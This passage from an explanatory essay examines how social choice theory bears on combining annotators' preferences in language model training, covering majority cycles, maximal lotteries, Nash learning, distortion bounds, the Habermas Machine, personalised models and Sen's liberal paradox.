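A language model can produce an enormous number of responses, so the theorem is realistic in that respect. But a cycle among three poor responses, or three paraphrases of one answer, makes little difference to what a model should say. It matters more whether some response beats all the others. Liu and colleagues prove that the chance of this also falls to zero, but much more slowly. With three annotators, halving that chance takes roughly four times as many responses.

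These results concern imaginary annotators. Liu and colleagues cite a 2001 article by Kurrild-Klitgaard as evidence that cycles occur in practice, but that article is about Danish voters. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) reports at least one cycle in 51 of the 57 subjects of MMLU, a test of language models' knowledge, but its "voters" are measures such as accuracy, running time and length of output. The researchers searched every set of three of their six measures, so they had many chances to find a cycle in each subject. Their result is more like the earlier one about rankings of cities than like a result about people judging a chatbot.

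The CoVal dataset, where people rank four chatbot responses, is closer to what we need. Holliday and colleagues report that in 1,320 of its 1,399 profiles, participants did not all agree on any way of dividing the responses into a better and a worse group. Such widespread disagreement need not produce a majority cycle. In the models from an earlier section, the chance of having no Condorcet winner among four options ranges from 2.5 to 17.5 per cent. To know which figure is nearer the truth, we would have to count cycles in annotators' actual rankings, because we can't work out their frequency from the theorem.

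### When the choice of rule stops mattering

The Luce model also gives a reason for optimism. With weights of 4, 2 and 1 and many annotators, A is ranked first by 57 per cent of them, beats B by 67 to 33 per cent and beats C by 80 to 20. Plurality, both kinds of runoff, the Borda count and pairwise comparison all elect A.

In 2018 Noothigattu and colleagues looked for general conditions under which many voting rules agree. They were building a model of people's combined moral preferences from the Moral Machine experiment, in which millions of people judged dilemmas involving self-driving cars. Roughly, the rules agree on an option if, for every rival, any ranking that puts the option above the rival is at least as common as the same ranking with the two swapped.

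Where this holds, the preferences determine the winner, so the model's behaviour is not arbitrary in the sense of depending on the choice of rule. The condition suits people who are all reading the same scale with some error, but it fails for the 39 voters of the earlier cycle. Among them, ABC is more common than BAC, which favours A over B, but BCA is more common than ACB, which favours B over A. The condition could also fail for students who want different college advice because they have different incomes.

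Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) ask in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* why standard training works well in practice even though it can violate majority preferences. They find conditions under which training respects these preferences. According to Dong and colleagues, the result holds when a single evaluator labels each comparison.

The simplest case shows why this helps. Suppose one person labels each pair of responses once, preferring A to B, A to C and B to C. A has two wins, B has one and C has none, so the Borda count and the pairwise results give the same ranking, although each pairwise "majority" is only one person.

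Those labels may not match the majorities in the wider group. In the previous section's example, three of the five annotators rank the responses ABC and two rank them BCA. If a randomly chosen annotator labels each pair, B wins both of its comparisons 40 per cent of the time and A wins both of its comparisons 36 per cent of the time, although a majority prefers A to B. In the remaining 24 per cent of cases the labels form a cycle, although the annotators' majorities do not. The condition makes training faithful to its labels, but they may still be a poor sample of what people think.

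### Randomising over a cycle

When majorities form a cycle, a model could give different responses at random instead of always giving the same one. A maximal lottery is a way of assigning probabilities to the options so that no option or other lottery beats it on average. Kreweras introduced the idea, and Peter Fishburn later developed it.

In the cycle of 39 voters, A beats B by 11 votes, B beats C by 15 and C beats A by 13. The maximal lottery picks A with probability 15/39, B with probability 13/39 and C with probability 11/39. Each option's weight is the margin of the vote between the other two. We can check the lottery against each option:

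| Rival | Margin if the lottery picks A | Margin if it picks B | Margin if it picks C | Average margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −11 | +13 | (−13 × 11 + 11 × 13)/39 = 0 |
| B | +11 | 0 | −15 | (15 × 11 − 11 × 15)/39 = 0 |
| C | −13 | +15 | 0 | (−15 × 13 + 13 × 15)/39 = 0 |

The lottery ties with every option, so it also ties with any mixture of them. Other probabilities would not produce all these ties. For example, if each option had a one-third chance, B would beat the lottery by an average of 1.3 votes.

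Randomising still rules out some options. If everybody ranks a fourth option, D, immediately below A, the lottery beats D by an average of 15 votes and never picks it. The lottery always picks a Condorcet winner when there is one, so for the five annotators it would choose A every time, whereas the Borda count elects B.

Developers can get close to this result by training a model against responses from its earlier versions. This is a form of Nash learning from human feedback, which produces a maximal lottery when there is no penalty for moving away from the starting model.

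The lottery is a good answer to someone who asks why one option in a cycle should win every time, since no option has to. If developers run it honestly, nobody controls the draw. But anyone who proposes it accepts that the preferences don't determine the result, and there are several objections to deciding by chance.

The lottery is unbeatable only before the draw. Afterwards, a majority of 11 to 15 votes prefers some other option to the one drawn. Two people with the same moral question could also get opposite advice, and neither could learn from the model why their answers differ. Using a lottery may be acceptable for choosing between styles of poem, but it is a strange way to advise people about a medical decision.

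Repeated requests are another problem, because they can make a small probability of a dangerous response almost as bad as a certainty. Suppose A and B are two ways of refusing to explain something dangerous, and C explains it. The lottery picks C only 28 per cent of the time, but someone who asks ten times has a 96 per cent chance of seeing it at least once.

The outcome again depends on the choice of rule, because there is more than one reasonable lottery. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) studies methods that give people no reason to misreport their preferences. Its main example is picking one person at random and following their preferences. For the 39 voters, this gives A, B and C probabilities of 13/39, 14/39 and 12/39. B beats that lottery by an average of about one vote. The maximal lottery avoids this defeat but can give people a reason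 to misreport, so developers have to decide which property matters more.

Liu and colleagues value Nash learning because a model that mixes its responses can preserve minority views. But they also prove that the model mixes only when there is no Condorcet winner. In one of their examples, three responses form a cycle but a fourth beats each with between 51 and 53 per cent of the vote, so the fourth gets all the probability. If annotators' preferences resemble those in political elections, where a Condorcet winner nearly always exists, Nash learning will usually settle on one response too.

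*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) proposes methods that give groups influence in proportion to their size. A setting moves the result between proportional influence and the majority's ranking, but at every finite value the result can contradict a consistent majority ranking. We should expect this, because a method cannot both give 49 per cent of people a substantial share of the responses and let the other 51 per cent decide every time.

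Holliday and colleagues found that, when the penalty for departing from the starting model was weak, moving a response up one person's ranking could make the model less likely to give it. This happened in about 5 per cent of the CoVal profiles that were sensitive to a single person. A penalty ten times as strong removed these cases, but it also keeps the model closer to what it was likely to say before anyone gave feedback. When the researchers trained actual models, the results mostly matched the theory. There were some exceptions in extreme cases, where people strongly supported a response that the starting model hardly ever gave, and training shifted the probability to one that the starting model gave more often.

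### How much usefulness can a rule lose?

Another approach is to work out how bad the chosen response could be, given that rules can disagree. Suppose each response has a usefulness between 0 and 1 for each person. *Distortion* is the average usefulness of the best response divided by the average usefulness of what the method chooses, in the worst case that fits the comparisons. A distortion of 1 means no loss, while a distortion of 5 means that people might get only a fifth of the average usefulness that was possible.

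Some loss is unavoidable because comparisons reveal little about strength of preference. Suppose 60 people get a usefulness of 0.1 from Y and nothing from Z, while 40 people get 1 from Z and nothing from Y. Z is much more useful on average (0.40 against 0.06). Whether comparisons reveal this depends on how reliably people choose the option more useful to them. In the Bradley–Terry formula, we can represent that reliability with a number η that multiplies differences in usefulness.

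If η is 10, the 60 people choose Y only 73 per cent of the time because they prefer it only slightly, while the other 40 almost always choose Z. Z therefore wins 56 per cent of all comparisons. If η is 50, the 60 people choose Y more than 99 per cent of the time, so Y wins about 60 per cent. More decisive annotators give less information about how much the choice matters to them.

Halpern and colleagues report bounds that Gölz and colleagues proved in 2025. Without a penalty for leaving the starting model, the worst-case distortion of standard training grows at least in proportion to η and at most in proportion to η². For Nash learning, it is at most about η/2 when η is large. No method can improve on that bound in the worst case if each annotator makes only one comparison. This is a strong argument for Nash learning over standard training, but when η is 50, Nash learning's guarantee still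 allows a loss of up to about 96 per cent.

*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (2026) is more favourable to standard training. When the responses used for training have the same distribution as the starting model's own output, standard training can produce a model nearly as useful on average as the best possible one. When the distributions differ, some loss is unavoidable, but it is moderate unless the mismatch is extreme. This is compatible with the earlier study, whose bound for standard training covers every way of choosing responses to compare, including ones that no sensible developer would use. The result also gives developers a reason to control how responses are sampled, which was enough to change the Borda winner in the previous section.

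These bounds answer the complaint that the result might have nothing to do with what people want, at least if we care about average usefulness. They do not determine which of two nearly equal responses should win, and a good average does not guarantee that every group does well. One response might give everybody a benefit of 2, while another gives half the people 3 and the other half 1. The averages are the same, but many people would consider the first response fairer.

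Halpern and colleagues explain that one comparison per person cannot distinguish a group that is indifferent between two responses from one that is bitterly and evenly divided. Under certain assumptions, two comparisons per person are enough to work out what types of people there are and how common each type is. Developers could then aim for fairness as well as a high average, but they would still have to decide how much weight to give fairness.

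### Choosing the rule in public

Developers can make that decision openly. Conitzer and colleagues argued in 2024 that social choice theory should guide how developers handle conflicting feedback, including whose feedback they collect and how they combine it. Mishra proposed that developers name their voting rule in the model card, a document that describes how they built and tested a model. An and Du observe in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) that many machine learning systems already apply social choice rules, often "without explicit normative scrutiny".

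A public rule would let outsiders check whether the developer followed it and debate whether it was a good choice. It would also partly answer the complaint that nobody can justify the outcome, just as a fair rule fixed in advance does in an election.

Naming the rule would not be enough, though. A developer that says only "We used the Borda count" leaves out how often each response appeared, whether it discarded minority labels, which model training started from and the order of the stages, all of which can change the result. A developer can also train several versions of a model, see how each behaves, and then publish the method behind the one it likes, like an official who announces the voting rule after reading the ballots. Publishing the method before collecting judgements would make this harder.

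Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, introduced in 2024, uses an explicit rule for a different purpose, which is to help a group find a statement they can agree on. A language model drafts several statements from the participants' written opinions. Another model predicts how each participant would rank them, and the system uses the Schulze method, one of the Condorcet methods described earlier, to combine the predicted rankings. Participants then criticise the winning statement, and the system writes new versions.

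Here a cycle is less of a problem because the system can add a better option instead of choosing among the existing ones. People can also reject a statement that misrepresents them. But the Schulze method works on predicted rankings, so errors in the predictions can change the winner. The language model also determines which statements are on the list, so whoever trains it has some of the power of a chair who sets the agenda. Letting participants write their own statements would limit that power, but using a well-studied voting rule does not.

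### Several models instead of one

All these methods try to combine people's judgements into one model. Halpern and colleagues describe proposals to keep the disagreement instead. Developers can divide annotators into groups and fit a reward model to each group's judgements, or look for a small set of reward models that together match the observed comparisons.

Three reward models are enough to represent the 39 voters. One ranks the options ABC, one BCA and one CAB, with weights of 13/39, 14/39 and 12/39. Each model is free of cycles, but together they reproduce every majority in the cycle exactly. The system could then show users several answers, let them choose a model, or itself pick one at random. Picking a model at random is the same as drawing one ballot at random, so the objections to randomised values apply again.

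A single language model may already behave a little like such a group. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) describes models that prefer A to B, B to C and C to A when researchers repeatedly ask them to compare pairs. It explains these cycles as a mixture of several consistent rankings that influence the model at different times. A cycle therefore does not necessarily mean that the model's answers are random, but averaging many answers can hide how much they vary between conversations.

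Personalised models go further by learning each user's preferences. Few users provide enough data to train a separate model, so developers usually adapt a shared model to each person, using a small set of numbers learned from a handful of that person's choices. This could give low-income students the information about grants that a single model had learned to leave out. In private matters, personalisation removes much of the need for a collective choice, so there is no group outcome to call arbitrary. But it can reinforce people's existing views and narrow the information they see, so some researchers want limits on it.

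Mishra recommends models for specific groups of users because of a theorem by Amartya Sen. Sen's example has one copy of a controversial novel and two people, Prude and Lewd:

| Person | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |
| Lewd | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it | Nobody reads it |

If Prude may decide whether to read the book or leave it unread, this rules out "Prude reads it". If Lewd has the same right, it rules out "nobody reads it". But both prefer Prude reading it to Lewd reading it, so respecting their unanimous preference rules out the only outcome left. Sen proved that no rule can always respect both unanimous preferences and the private choices of at least two people. (Mishra's own example, about whether a model should call a political party fascist, does not produce this conflict. One of its three answers is compatible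 with everything the example requires.)

Mishra infers that any model trained this way will be misaligned with every user in some respect, but Sen's theorem proves only that the conflict arises for some possible preferences. Personalised models do not escape the theorem either. If the book were a chatbot setting that allows explicit fiction, Prude would turn it off and Lewd would turn it on, although both would prefer that Prude had it on and Lewd had it off. Personalisation gives up unanimity here, and most people would probably accept that, because they do not think anyone's preferences about other people's reading should count.

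It is much harder to ignore other people's preferences when a response could harm them. A neighbour has a legitimate interest in whether a chatbot helps someone make a bomb, so users cannot each decide for themselves whether it should. Developers, governments or the public still have to agree on one rule for everybody, and people disagree about where many of these limits should be.
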